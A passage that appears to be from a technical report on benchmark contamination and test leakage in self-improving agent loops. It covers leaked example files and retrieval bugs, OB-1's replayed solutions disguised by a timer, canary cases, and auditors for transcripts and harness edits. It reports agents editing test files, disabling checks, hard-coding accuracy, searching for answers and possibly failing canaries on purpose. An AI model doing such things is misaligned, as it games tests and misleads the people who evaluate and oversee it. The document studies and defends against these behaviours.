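A gate compares two configurations of the same model, so one might expect contamination to affect both scores equally. Let $c$ be the fraction of hidden items the model saw in training, and let $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ be the changes in accuracy on seen and unseen items. The hidden score then changes by

$$c\,\Delta_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{new}}.$$

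Contamination cancels out only if the edit changes accuracy equally on seen and new items. That is plausible for an edit unrelated to how the solver finds its answer, such as a fix for a formatting error. In the airline example, $c$ is 0.2, $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$ is 30 points and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is zero, which gives the false gain of 6 points.

If the solver already recalls nearly all the answers to test items in its training data, its score on those items has little room to improve, so they can't show real progress. The same problem occurs when both configurations can read an old results file.

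An edit that discourages recall can lower the hidden score even if it improves the agent. Suppose the solver passes 18 of the 20 familiar items from memory, and an edit adds an instruction to rely only on the fare rules it has looked up. Accuracy on the 80 unfamiliar items rises by 5 points, a gain of 4 passes. Accuracy on the familiar items falls from 90 to 60 percent, a loss of 6. The hidden score drops by 2, and the gate rejects an edit that would have helped new customers.

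Hints that the proposer writes from memory don't cancel out either, because only the edited configuration contains them. The same is true if the edit adds a second model, for instance to check the solver's answers, and that model has seen test items that the solver has not.

A developer who knows which items are familiar can compare the gains on familiar and unfamiliar items. In the first example, the familiar items would gain 30 points and the rest would gain none. With the detector that finds only 8 of the 20 familiar items, the 20 flagged items would gain 12 points on average and the other 80 would gain 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

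Building the hidden set from items the model cannot have seen is more reliable. An airline could use requests its customers made after the model's training cutoff, as long as neither the requests nor their resolutions were published. These items would not have to match an older benchmark in difficulty, because the gate only compares two configurations on the same items.

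## Developers who put test content into prompts and examples

Developers can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they write or approve the prompts and examples used with the model. They can usually read the hidden test items too, because the permissions that keep those items from the proposer seldom apply to the person who built the test. That person can pass on an item's content in a single sentence.

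### From a failed item to a new rule

In the airline example, this leak might take five steps:

1. The gate runs, and the solver fails 30 of the 100 hidden items.
2. The developer wants to know why and opens a few of the failures.
3. In one of them, a customer cancelled a Basic fare three days before departure, and the solver charged 60 euros instead of 45.
4. The developer adds a rule about that fee to the prompt, or pastes in a corrected version of the conversation as a few-shot example.
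5. The developer runs the same 100 items again, sees a higher score and turns to the next failure.

All of this is ordinary debugging, and it would be the right way to work with development items. It causes a leak here because developers evaluate the rule on the same items they used to write it.

The developer also controls parts of the loop that the proposer may never edit, such as the starting prompt and the proposer's instructions. Telling the proposer to "look into cancellation fees on Basic fares" reveals the subject of a hidden item without quoting it. If the developer tuned the starting prompt on hidden items before the first round, both configurations compared at the gate contain rules leaked from those items. The comparison can still lead to good decisions, but the reported score is too high.

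A complete ban on reading hidden items would prevent developers from finding any that are wrong. Wahi describes a program that turned reviewers' comments into labels and marked a contract clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but got the label "compliant". The solver correctly reported the omission, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. If the hidden items had the same faulty labels, the gate would reward that deletion.

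One solution is to have a second person read the hidden failures. That person can correct or retire an item but does not write prompts. If the developer has used a hidden item to write a rule, that item belongs in the development set from then on, and the hidden set needs a replacement.

### Copying, paraphrasing and choosing

Hidden items can influence a prompt in ways that leave very different amounts of evidence:

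| What the developer does | What the prompt then contains | What a search for copied text finds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies an item | The customer's message and the correct reply | A long match |
| Paraphrases it as a rule | "Charge 45 euros for Basic fares cancelled two to four days ahead" | At most the number 45 |
| Chooses examples by their effect on the hidden score | Four conversations from the development set | Nothing |

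A copied item mainly helps the solver with that same item. Suppose a solver passes 70% of the 100 hidden items, and the example file contains five of those items, picked at random. The solver would have passed 3.5 of the five on average without the copies, so the copies add about 1.5 points. If the developer picked the five because the solver had failed them, the copies can add 5 points.

A paraphrased rule may also help new customers, so part of its effect on the score may reflect real improvement. The size of that part depends on where the rule came from and how often it applies.

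Choosing prompt examples by test score leaks information even when the prompt contains no hidden text. Suppose a developer has 40 development conversations and room for four in the prompt, tries 20 sets of four on the hidden items, and keeps the best. The choice carries at most 4.3 bits of information about the hidden items, but the winning set's score still benefits from luck, as would the best score among 20 useless edits. The developer can avoid this by choosing the set by its development score and running the hidden items only once, at the end.

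Wahi found a large gap of this kind while tuning a prompt for a model that rates code quality. The model's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80 percent of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. If the results for those 15 were the same in the full run, the match rate on the other 39 was about 41 percent. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the reference ratings for the 15 came from engineers, while those for the other 39 came from a model calibrated on the engineers' ratings.

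### Earlier warnings

Researchers had this problem before they built agents. Around 2020, they began to report that large language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that many of these studies had used far more labelled examples than that to choose the prompt's wording and other settings.

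They then tested what happens when a developer has only the handful of examples and must also use them to choose the prompt. One method, cross-validation, hides some of the examples and checks how well the model predicts their answers from the others. Another presents the examples one at a time and selects the prompt that leads the model to predict each next answer best. On average, both methods were only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than picking one with a large extra set of examples. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated how well models learn from a few examples.

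The extra examples were not necessarily the final test items, so the problem was often unreported tuning data rather than a leak from the test. But it shows that choosing a good prompt can depend heavily on information that never appears in the prompt.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by several researchers who later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), extended the warning to agents. Agent benchmarks are often small, and many at the time had no adequate hidden set. The paper argues that overfitting to these benchmarks is more serious than training contamination because a developer can program knowledge of the test items directly into the agent, in the extreme case as a lookup table that would score 100 percent.

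One of its examples is STeP, an agent that did very well on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. To reach a user's profile on the forum site, for instance, the agent added a set ending to the web address. This works for every user of that site, not just for one test item, but it fails on a site with different addresses. Whether such a procedure inflates the score therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure general web navigation, it needs hidden websites as well as hidden tasks.

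### The example file in TAU-bench

Developers who use someone else's agent can inherit a leak without reading a test item. This happened to Kapoor and colleagues, who took their airline agent and its contaminated example file from TAU-bench's official code repository.

They found the fault by analysing the logs of finished runs with Docent, a program that uses a language model to search for behaviour described in plain language. They excluded the agent from their results, which also removed 12 combinations of model and agent, with 550 transcripts, from their study of failures. According to the leaderboard's page, *TAU-bench Airline*, the scores were removed on December 8, 2025, and the valid replacement is a tool-calling agent.

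Kapoor and colleagues argue that nobody would have noticed the leak from the final scores alone. They are probably right, because a moderately high score looks the same with or without a leak. But a simple text comparison would probably have exposed the overlap without their expensive runs, since the example file and the test items were both available beforehand.

They call the agent's accuracy figures meaningless and do not estimate how much the leak inflated them. A solver benefits most on tasks whose solutions are in the prompt. On other tasks, the leaked examples do little more than show the expected procedure, as legitimate examples would. The effect therefore depends on how many test tasks the file contained. Even one could matter, because each of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks is worth 2 percentage points, and only 2 points separate the top two entries on the corrected leaderboard,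 at 56 percent, from the next two, at 54.

### When the closest example is the test item

A fixed example file can contain only a few test items, but many agents retrieve new examples for every task. The software searches a collection of solved problems and adds the most similar ones to the prompt. If the collection includes the hidden items, the closest match to item 17 is item 17 itself. The prompts for all 100 hidden items may then contain the answers, and the score could rise from 70 to 100 percent.

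tianpan.co's *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* (2026) tells of a team whose benchmark score rose for four quarters while user satisfaction did not. The team eventually discovered that its prompt template took examples from the same file that the evaluator read. The post names neither the team nor the product, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The University of Pennsylvania group that exposed the ForgeCode case also examined HAL's agent for USACO, a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. This agent retrieves similar solved problems before it writes a program. For 107 of the 307 problems, the retrieval step inserted a full solution to the problem the agent was attempting, labeled as a "similar" problem. The group counted 595 traces from 12 models that the leak had probably affected.

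The cause is probably a bug. A program that retrieves examples from the benchmark has to leave out the current problem, and this can easily fail, for instance if the same problem is stored under two identifiers. The models didn't have to do anything wrong to benefit, because they were using what looked like ordinary reference material.

The 107 problems make up 35 percent of the benchmark, so the leak could have added at most 35 points to any model's score. The gain must be smaller for a model that could solve some of those problems unaided. The log analysis that had exposed the TAU-bench leak covered four benchmarks, not including USACO.

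### Pilot and OB-1 on Terminal-Bench

In 2026, the Terminal-Bench team removed two submissions whose developers had given the solver test material. Pilot, from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of its setup. The Pennsylvania group found that the solver had read test files in 415 of 429 traces.

QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by reusing code from its *continuous integration* system, which runs tests automatically whenever a programmer changes the software. The explanation is plausible, because such a system normally needs the tests and its developers have no reason to hide them. But the solver read the files in 97 percent of the traces, so QuantFlow could have discovered the mistake by checking a few. The team invited the company to resubmit.

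Pilot's leak is close to direct access, since the solver opened test files. It belongs with the indirect leaks because the solver got its copy from the developer's setup code, not by breaking into the grader's storage.

OpenBlock's OB-1 was more elaborate. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) describes an archived copy of the software that contained recordings of successful runs for 48 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (54 percent), one per task. The recordings dated from February 24 to March 6, and the submission appeared on the leaderboard on March 7.

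A setting disguised as a model name identified the task and indicated whether to use a recording. When a recording was to be used, the software added an instruction to the prompt telling the solver to read it first and use it as guidance. The software also lowered the model's reasoning effort from very high to medium. A timer then delayed the end of the run so that it lasted 0.8 to 1.5 times as long as the original.

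Monk Z develops a rival agent and writes with obvious relish, but the post quotes the relevant code. The Terminal-Bench team also confirms that OB-1 stored solutions, though it says they were encrypted. Monk Z found them in ordinary text files and says only the model-name setting was disguised.

OpenBlock publicly apologised for the stored solutions. It had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, and said at the time that it had not known this was against the rules. The stored solutions are very unlikely to have been an accident, because the delay does not help solve a task and makes a replayed run look normal.

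Even so, the recordings added fewer than 54 points to the score. OB-1 must have solved each recorded task at least once, though perhaps with help from the guides or earlier recordings, so the recordings mostly made occasional successes reliable. A recording could make OB-1 succeed nearly every time on a task it normally solved in one run out of five, but could add little on a task it already solved in four out of five.

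Under the Terminal-Bench rules, a submitter cheats by giving an agent information about specific tasks, deliberately or not. Stein and colleagues define developer cheating more narrowly, as covertly passing answers to the model. Even if QuantFlow's explanation is true, Pilot's upload would count as cheating under the Terminal-Bench rules, though not under the narrower definition. The difference matters when deciding on a penalty, but an accidental leak inflates a score just as much as a deliberate one.

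### Leaks written by coding agents

The Pennsylvania group suggests that some developers may not have written these leaks themselves. Many now ask a coding agent to write the harness. If asked to raise a benchmark score, the agent may find the tasks, tests and earlier traces on the developer's machine and turn them into a file of lessons. The developer sees a higher score and accepts a change of several thousand lines without reading all of it.

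This could explain Pilot's upload, since a coding agent adapting an existing test system for a new purpose might well copy the step that uploads the tests. It is a poor explanation for OB-1. A coding agent could have written the code for the replay and the delay, but someone probably asked for them or at least knew about them. TAU-bench's example file is from a time when coding agents wrote much less of this kind of software. QuantFlow and OpenBlock have not blamed a coding agent in their public explanations, so this remains a hypothesis.

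The risk is real because self-improving systems already use coding agents as proposers. A developer may restrict the proposer and then use a second coding agent, with full access to the disk, to fix a bug in the surrounding software. The second agent can read the hidden items and write what it learns into the starting prompt or the example file, so it needs the same restrictions as the proposer. The simplest way to impose them is to keep the hidden items on another machine that returns only a score to the development machine.

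### Checking the text of a prompt

The ten-word limit in Wahi's system PROCTOR catches copied sentences but not paraphrases. Suppose item 17 begins, "I need to cancel my Basic fare to Lisbon because my sister moved her wedding to June." An example that repeats most of this sentence would fail the check. A rule that begins "If a customer wants to cancel a Basic fare because of a wedding" would pass, because it shares at most two consecutive words with the item.

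In PROCTOR, a language model makes this comparison using only development cases. The check therefore limits memorisation of the development set but cannot detect text that came from a hidden item. Ordinary software has to do that by comparing each edit with the hidden items on a machine that neither the proposer nor the prompt's author can read. The software should return only "pass" or "fail", and it has to ignore text from the airline's policy document, which may legitimately appear in both the edit and the hidden items.

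The software needs to check the complete prompt that the solver receives, not just the template. A retrieval agent's template might contain only a placeholder for similar examples. The test solutions appear only after the software fills in that placeholder, so checking the stored configuration would have missed the USACO leak.

Another check is to search for *unique identifiers*, such as names, booking codes or file names that occur in only one item. This can catch a paraphrase that keeps the customer's booking code. It would also have caught OB-1 easily, since each recording's file name was the name of its task.

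PROCTOR applies its strictest rules to examples because, Wahi reasons, an example can overfit simply by being copied, while an instruction can overfit only by being too narrow. Each new example must therefore use placeholders, state a general principle, and show one wrong and one right action. If its author can't name a principle, the example probably teaches only a single case.

Anonymising an example can also hide a leak. If a developer copies test item 17 and replaces the customer's name, the city and the booking code, the search for unique identifiers finds nothing. With enough small changes, the copy no longer shares any run of ten words with the original either. The software should therefore run both checks before anyone anonymises the material, and store each example with a record of its source.

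The people or models that write the edits also need to be told the limits. PROCTOR's software rejected any edit with more than one new example, but the instructions to its language models allowed three. This mismatch caused both recorded rejections for too many examples, and the only consequence was a few retries.

The strongest protection is to keep examples and tests in separate stores and give the retrieval code access only to the examples. The code then cannot return a hidden item even if its search has a bug. Before each run, the evaluator can also compare the identifiers of the available examples with those of the hidden items and stop if any match. Items from the same family must still go in the same store. Separate stores also do not prevent a developer from choosing examples by their effect on the hidden test score, so the use of that score must be limited too.

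### Would the rule survive a new test?

Text checks cannot determine whether a paraphrased rule is legitimate. It is more useful to ask, as Wahi does, whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case.

The airline's policy contains the sentence "Customers may cancel any booking free of charge within 24 hours of making it." This is a *domain rule* because, although it includes a specific number and may fix failures on several hidden test items, it would be just as correct for 100 new items.

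Now suppose the developer reads three failed items in which the solver should have refused a refund because the customer had a non-refundable ticket. The customers asked for 310, 340 and 420 euros, so the developer writes, "Refuse refunds above 300 euros." The solver now passes all three items, but the agent would also wrongly refuse a new customer with a flexible ticket who may be entitled to 500 euros. This *item rule* adds 3 points to the hidden score but makes the agent worse.

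A reviewer who sees only the prompt may not be able to tell that the 24-hour rule comes from the airline's policy and the 300-euro rule does not, since both sound like policy. In PROCTOR, the Teacher decides whether to approve an edit, and it also reads only text. In about fifty rounds, it approved six edits that later lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Wahi accepts that the Teacher's approval guarantees nothing. Requiring a citation to a paragraph of the policy for each rule with a specific value would let a reviewer check where the rule came from, and no paragraph could be cited for the 300-euro rule.

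Even a correct domain rule can inflate the score if the developer chose it because of a hidden item. Suppose an agent fails 30 percent of customers because of 300 rare rules in the airline's handbook, each of which affects one customer in a thousand. It also fails 30 of the 100 hidden items, each involving a different one of these rules. The developer copies those 30 rules from the handbook into the prompt, and the hidden score rises from 70 to 100 percent. The 30 rules apply to only 3 percent of new customers, so the true success rate rises from 70 to 73 percent, and the other 27 points gained on the hidden set are inflation.

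OB-1's eight guides to particular kinds of task raise the same difficulty. One explains the programming language and classic strategies of Core War, a game in which small programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. That information would still be correct if all the tasks were new. Another ranks specific inputs that get past a filter for web pages, which is much closer to an answer. Monk Z considers such guides defensible if the developer discloses them. Disclosure makes the submission honest, but the score will still be too high if the developer chose the guides' subjects by looking at the test.

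The airline's developer can avoid this choice by giving the solver the entire handbook or a tool for searching it. The solver then has access to all 300 rare rules, whichever 30 appear in the hidden set. TAU-bench similarly supplies a policy document for each domain.

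## Detecting a leak when its route is unknown

Searching for copied text can find test content in a prompt, and comparing runs with an empty cache to runs with a populated one can reveal data left over from earlier runs. But a developer has to suspect the right channel first. Other methods look for effects that many channels share, such as a correct answer that the solver could not have reached legitimately.

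### The full stop in a contract

Wahi discovered the cached answers in PROCTOR's early runs because of a badly written test case. One of the 47 cases in the commercial contract suite mistakenly required the solver to report a single full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible analysis of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest solver fails the case every time. The solvers with file access passed it, which meant their perfect scores could not be genuine.

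Wahi now plants such *unpassable cases* on purpose and calls them canary cases. They differ from canary strings, which only mark copies of a file. They work like the fake credentials that security teams leave on a network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use those credentials, so any use suggests an intruder. PROCTOR's rule needs only one such case per suite. If a solver scores 100 percent, the software starts an audit for leaks before it accepts any edit.

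With this method, the developer doesn't need to know how the answers got out, but there is little evidence that it works. Wahi's record of 13 rejections and reversals over roughly fifty iterations includes one alarm from an unpassable case, in which a solver had used a cached answer. That alarm probably came from the original accident, not from a case planted on purpose.

### Writing an unpassable case

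For the airline agent, the developer could write a conversation in which a customer asks for the reference number of an earlier complaint. The customer database contains no such complaint, so an honest solver replies that it can't find one. The answer key nevertheless lists "KX-40719" as the correct answer. A solver that gives this number must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the key.

A developer could prepare such a case as follows:

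1. Write a task that looks like the others in the hidden set.
2. Choose a reference answer that the solver can neither derive nor guess.
3. Store this answer wherever the software stores the real ones.
4. Run the case in a clean environment and confirm that the solver fails it.
5. Leave the case out of the score, and raise an alarm whenever a solver passes it.

The second step prevents most false alarms. A yes-or-no question with the wrong answer in the key would be a poor choice, because a solver could match the key by making an honest mistake. With a random five-digit number, the chance of a lucky match is only 1 in 100,000. The grader should also require an exact match, since a lenient model judge might accept an answer that differs from the key.

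The third step matters because a leaked cache can reveal the planted answer only if the cache contains it.

The alarm in the last step is more sensitive than PROCTOR's, which needs a perfect score. The old results file in the airline example raised the score from 70 to 82, so it would never have triggered PROCTOR's rule. An alarm on the planted case could catch this leak, but only if the file happened to include that case. If a leak exposes a random 12 percent of the answers and the solver copies them all, the chance that at least one of $k$ planted cases reveals it is roughly

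$$1-(1-0.12)^k.$$

That is 12 percent for one case, 47 percent for five and 72 percent for ten. Additional cases require extra runs but do not affect the score.

The planted case should not count towards the score, because otherwise the gate would reward any edit that helped the solver pass it. The case should also be in the hidden set. If it were in the development set, an ordinary failure report could reveal the expected number to the proposer, which might add it to the prompt and set off the alarm when there was no leak.

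Unpassable cases can detect leaks through channels nobody has thought of, as Wahi argues, but only if those channels carry the planted answer. If the hidden items come from a public benchmark, copies on the web will not include a case the developer has just written, and the model cannot have seen that case in training. The method therefore misses most search-time and training contamination. It also misses leaks that reveal only the task text or let the proposer benefit from repeated scores.

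### Solvers that fail on purpose

A solver with the answer key can avoid the alarm by failing the planted case. Under PROCTOR's rule, it doesn't need to know which case was planted, because failing any case prevents a perfect score. If the alarm instead depends on the planted case itself, the solver has to recognise that case.

A capable solver could easily recognise the full stop, since no reviewer would call it a fatal violation. The complaint number is harder to recognise because it looks like an ordinary answer. The solver would have to search the database to find that the number is missing, and a solver that just copies answers has little reason to do that. Wahi has not observed a solver failing such a case on purpose, but accepts that it may have happened unnoticed.

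A solver could also escape detection without meaning to. If it looked for evidence before using leaked answers, it would reject the unsupported complaint number but keep the correct answers to the other items, so its score would rise without triggering an alarm. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it checked a decoded BrowseComp answer with a web search.

Deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*, often leaves no sign in the finished answer. METR (2025) tested automatic monitors on MALT, a dataset of agent runs containing suspicious behaviour, both natural and prompted. Access to the agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the agent's code. An evaluator who sees only final answers therefore has little chance of telling a deliberate failure from an honest one.

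### Reading transcripts with a language model

Traces can reveal leaks that an unpassable case misses, such as when an agent retrieves a public solution. But a large evaluation produces too many traces for people to read. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents more than 21,000 times for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and used Docent to search the logs of four benchmarks. Besides the contaminated example file in TAU-bench, they found agents that had searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

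CAISI built its own search program and applied it to old evaluation logs, including those from 40 Cybench tasks, 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 15 tasks from a private version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities. People checked every case that CAISI reported as successful cheating, and CAISI used what it learned to improve the program. The reported cases are therefore fairly reliable, but the human check does not show how many cases the program missed.

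Five models each attempted every SWE-bench Verified task once, for a total of 2,490 runs. CAISI confirmed the two runs in which o3 looked up newer code, and five others in which a model passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, for instance by disabling a check in the code. These five are grader gaming rather than leaks. CAISI reports rates of 0.1 percent for the lookups and 0.2 percent for the grader gaming, and describes both as lower bounds.

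Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, and o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances. These edits didn't affect the scores because the grader restores those files first. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later versions of a project in its git history, but never at the official fix for its own task.

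A reviewer therefore has to record attempts to find the answers separately from successes. Only successes can inflate the score, but attempts are a useful warning, because an edit that makes the solver search for answers more often may cause leaks once the solver finds an open channel.

The rarity of successful leaks also makes false alarms a serious problem. When METR allowed its monitors to flag 5 percent of harmless runs, the best of them caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad ones. Suppose a monitor with 85 percent recall reads 1,000 traces, 3 of which contain a leak. The share of its alarms that are real is

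$$\frac{0.85 \times 3}{0.85 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 997} \approx 0.05.$$

The monitor would flag about 52 of the 1,000 traces, and two or three of those flagged would contain a leak. That leaves far fewer traces to review, but reporting all 52 as leaks would be a mistake. Results on real runs may be worse, because MALT contains few natural examples and the prompted ones are often obvious.

CAISI encourages other evaluators to search their transcripts and publish what they find. A published list of tricks would help developers write better search instructions.

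### Meerkat and patterns across many runs

A model that reads one trace at a time can miss a leak that becomes clear only over many runs. Suppose the airline solver states the correct fee for item 17 without opening the fare table. In a single trace, this could be a lucky guess. But if it happens in nine out of ten runs of item 17, while the solver nearly always opens the table for other questions about Basic fares, the solver probably got the answer from somewhere else.

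Meerkat, the program Stein and colleagues used to find the ForgeCode case, looks for such patterns by grouping similar traces before a language model examines them. The ForgeCode traces show why grouping helps. A solver that submits six correct links without analysing the data in one run of the network task might just be careless and lucky, but that explanation is much less plausible when all five passing runs do the same. Only nine of the 364 successful traces were confirmed cases, so a reviewer who picked 30 at random would have had only a 54 percent chance of opening any of them. All nine came from two tasks, so grouping the traces by task would put them side by side.

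The method still depends on the judgement of the model that searches the groups, and weaker models did much worse on the ForgeCode traces. Stein and colleagues also lowered some of their counts after further checks, so the first counts from such a search need checking before they are used as measurements.

Comparing traces helps less when a leak affects every run in the same way, because there are no clean runs to compare with. The reviewer can then find the leak only if the traces show it directly, as they did when Pilot's solver opened test files in nearly every run.

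### The Meta-Agent Challenge

Monitors are easier to trust if someone has tested them on runs in which agents cheated. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind on a system that resembles an improvement loop.

In the benchmark, a coding agent acts as the proposer. It has 12 or 24 hours to write a program that solves one type of task, such as maths problems, science questions or software repairs. It can test versions of the program on a development set, and it learns the overall accuracy and which items the program got right. The hidden test set is used only once, after the time is up.

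The proposer works in one container. A second container holds the answers to both sets, runs the submitted program, and returns only the limited feedback. Using the hidden test set requires a secret key, which the software adds to the proposer's container only after development ends.

After each run, an auditor built on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the stored files and returns a verdict of "clean", "suspicious" or "cheating", with its evidence. Its instructions list signs such as stored answers, access to restricted files and repeated guesses at the same item. They also list a very high score from a very simple program, which could expose a leak even if the auditor cannot identify how it happened. This sign can cause false alarms, because Lu and colleagues found that the best programs for the reasoning tasks had fairly simple designs.

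To test the auditor, the researchers needed runs that contained violations. The models almost always refused direct instructions to attack the benchmark, so the researchers withheld the credential that the finished program needed to call a language model. This put the proposer under strong pressure to find another way to score. Seven of the eight trials ended in clear violations, and the eighth produced a valid program. The auditor's verdict matched a human annotator's in all eight.

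This is a good result, but the sample is very small. An auditor that agreed with the human only 69 percent of the time would match all eight verdicts in about 1 in 20 such tests. Only one trial was clean, so the test gives almost no information about false alarms. The missing credential may also have encouraged other violations, such as using an unauthorised model, more than it encouraged attempts to get test answers.

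The auditor flagged five of the 117 ordinary runs in the main experiment. In one ordinary development run, a model extracted reference labels. According to Lu and colleagues, none of the five flagged runs raised its hidden test score through its violation, because the containers and access limits made every attempt ineffective. One flagged run on maths problems scored 1.7 percent on the hidden set, while the same model's other two runs scored 25.0 and 38.3 percent.

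The auditor identified the attempts, but the isolation protected the scores. Neither could remove any knowledge of the test items that the models already had. The benchmark reuses public test items, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying models may have seen them in training.

### Auditing edits for tampering

A developer can also inspect the edits themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies edits that make an agent look better without improving it, or that break a rule, such as one about access or record-keeping. In one example, two lines hidden in a larger edit replace the agent's recorded accuracy with a fixed 1.0.

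Tampering is a broader subject than leaks. The paper classifies it by the part of the loop it affects and by which of seven obligations it violates. Only one obligation, respect for access boundaries, directly covers the use of held-out data. The two false lines in the example involve no test content.

To measure how well models detect tampering, Wang and colleagues took real edits from three self-improving systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert further changes in matched pairs. Both changes in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation, so the researchers knew which changes an auditor should flag.

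They set two tasks. In the easier one, the auditor judged lines that the researchers had already marked. In the harder one, it had to find the tampering within the whole edit. The results for five of the auditors were:

| Auditor | Accuracy on marked lines | Tampering found | Harmless changes flagged | Cost of the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
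| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Random guessing gave 49.6 percent accuracy on the marked lines. The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. A simple classifier based on the words in an edit reached 56.2 percent, so wording alone is a weak sign of tampering. This suggests that keyword filters, like the one PROCTOR uses to block instructions to read files, would miss most tampering.

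Real tampering may be harder or easier to find than these inserted examples. One model wrote all of them, and two of the auditors in the table belong to that model's family. The matched pairs should limit any advantage this gives those two auditors, since the same model also wrote the harmless versions.

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, chosen for its low cost, to audit published runs. Luna flagged 84.6 percent of iterations for tampering in the agent-design system ADAS, 73.6 percent in HyperAgents, 63.1 percent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and 18.3 percent in AFlow. It also flagged 29.6 percent of iterations in ScientistOne, an automated research system that does not rewrite its own harness.

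These percentages are probably too uncertain to serve as rates of tampering. Nobody has verified labels for the real edits, and the 6.3 percent false-alarm rate applies to each harmless change, while a single iteration can contain many changes. If an iteration contained ten harmless changes and each had an independent 6.3 percent chance of causing an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

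$$1-(1-0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

Ordinary edits probably cause fewer alarms than this, because the harmless changes in the test were written to resemble tampering. AFlow's low rate also shows that Luna doesn't raise many alarms for every system. But the calculation shows that an auditor with a low error rate per change can still report problems in a large share of clean iterations.

The final best agents in the audit still carried an average of 5.2 flagged changes in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some of these changes had entered within the first ten iterations and lasted through runs of 80 to 100 iterations. If leaked test content persists in the same way, an audit of only the latest edit will miss it. The auditor has to check either the complete final configuration or every edit that led to it.

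### Access, false alarms and blind spots

The methods need different kinds of access and fail in different situations:

| Method | What it requires | False alarms | Leaks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpassable cases | Permission to add items to the hidden set | Very few if nobody can guess the answer | Partial leaks, web copies and training data |
| Review of single traces | Complete traces | Many if leaks are rare | Patterns that appear only across runs |
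| Search across traces | Many complete traces and a capable model | Depend strongly on the model | Leaks that look the same in every run |
| Audit of edits | Each edit and the code it changes | Accumulate over large edits | Leaks that need no suspicious edit, such as caches and web copies |

Unpassable cases are the easiest check to start with, and if an agent passes a well-written one, that is strong evidence of a leak. Failing them all is much weaker evidence that there is no leak. Trace reviews cover more channels but require people to check the results. An audit of edits is most useful when the proposer can change code, because it can then reopen a channel that the developer had closed.

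All three kinds of trace or edit review depend on complete records. These reviews can miss content that the software loads silently, like ForgeCode's AGENTS.md file, unless the traces include the exact prompt the model received.

Better logging doesn't help with every leak. A solver that remembers a test item from training may recall the answer and then write a convincing derivation, so its trace will look as if it had solved the problem.

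When the loop repeatedly uses hidden-set scores to select edits or few-shot examples, the leak is even harder to detect, because there may be no cheating in any edit or trace. A log of the gate's decisions shows how often the loop used the hidden set, which indicates the risk, but not whether a particular gain was luck. The only visible symptom may be that the hidden score rises while the agent's results on new tasks stay the same.

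## Measuring how much a leak raised the score

A confirmed leak proves that test content reached the solver, but the solver might have passed the item anyway. Gemini Deep Research found published answers to 60 of its 100 MedQA questions, but *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that the agent scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without it. An agent that already scores 97 percent can gain at most 3 points from leaked answers.

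Inflation therefore depends on how much the leak changed the results on the affected items:

$$\text{inflation} = e \times (a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $e$ is the share of items exposed, $a_{\text{leak}}$ is the solver's accuracy on those items with the leak, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ is what its accuracy on them would have been without the leak. The old results file in the airline example held answers to 12 items that the solver used to fail, so the inflation was $0.12 \times (1 - 0) = 12$ points. If the file had held answers to 12 items picked at random, the solver would have passed about 70 percent of them without the leak, and the inflation would have been 3.6 points.

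Evaluators can read $e$ and $a_{\text{leak}}$ from a trace, but they have to estimate $a_{\text{clean}}$ because it describes runs that never took place. They do this in three ways. In a *clean re-run*, they repeat the exposed items with the channel closed. In a *comparison by exposure*, they use the solver's accuracy on items that did not leak. In a *substitution*, they use results from another configuration that had no leak.

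### Four baselines for MedMCQA

MedMCQA is the best case for a comparison by exposure because so many of its answers leaked. Tongyi Deep Research opened a page with the answer for 507 questions, so $e$ is 24.3 percent. For 183 of these, it also opened a page that had the question's wording but no answer. It got 90.2 percent of those 183 right and 97.5 percent of the other 324, or 94.9 percent of all 507.

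The estimate of inflation then depends on which accuracy stands in for $a_{\text{clean}}$:

| Baseline | Accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no suspicious link | 90.2% | 1.1 points |
| Questions with a suspicious link only | 84.4% | 2.5 points |
| All questions, with search turned off | 72.5% | 5.4 points |
| Questions whose wording appeared on a page, without the answer | 61.7% | 8.0 points |

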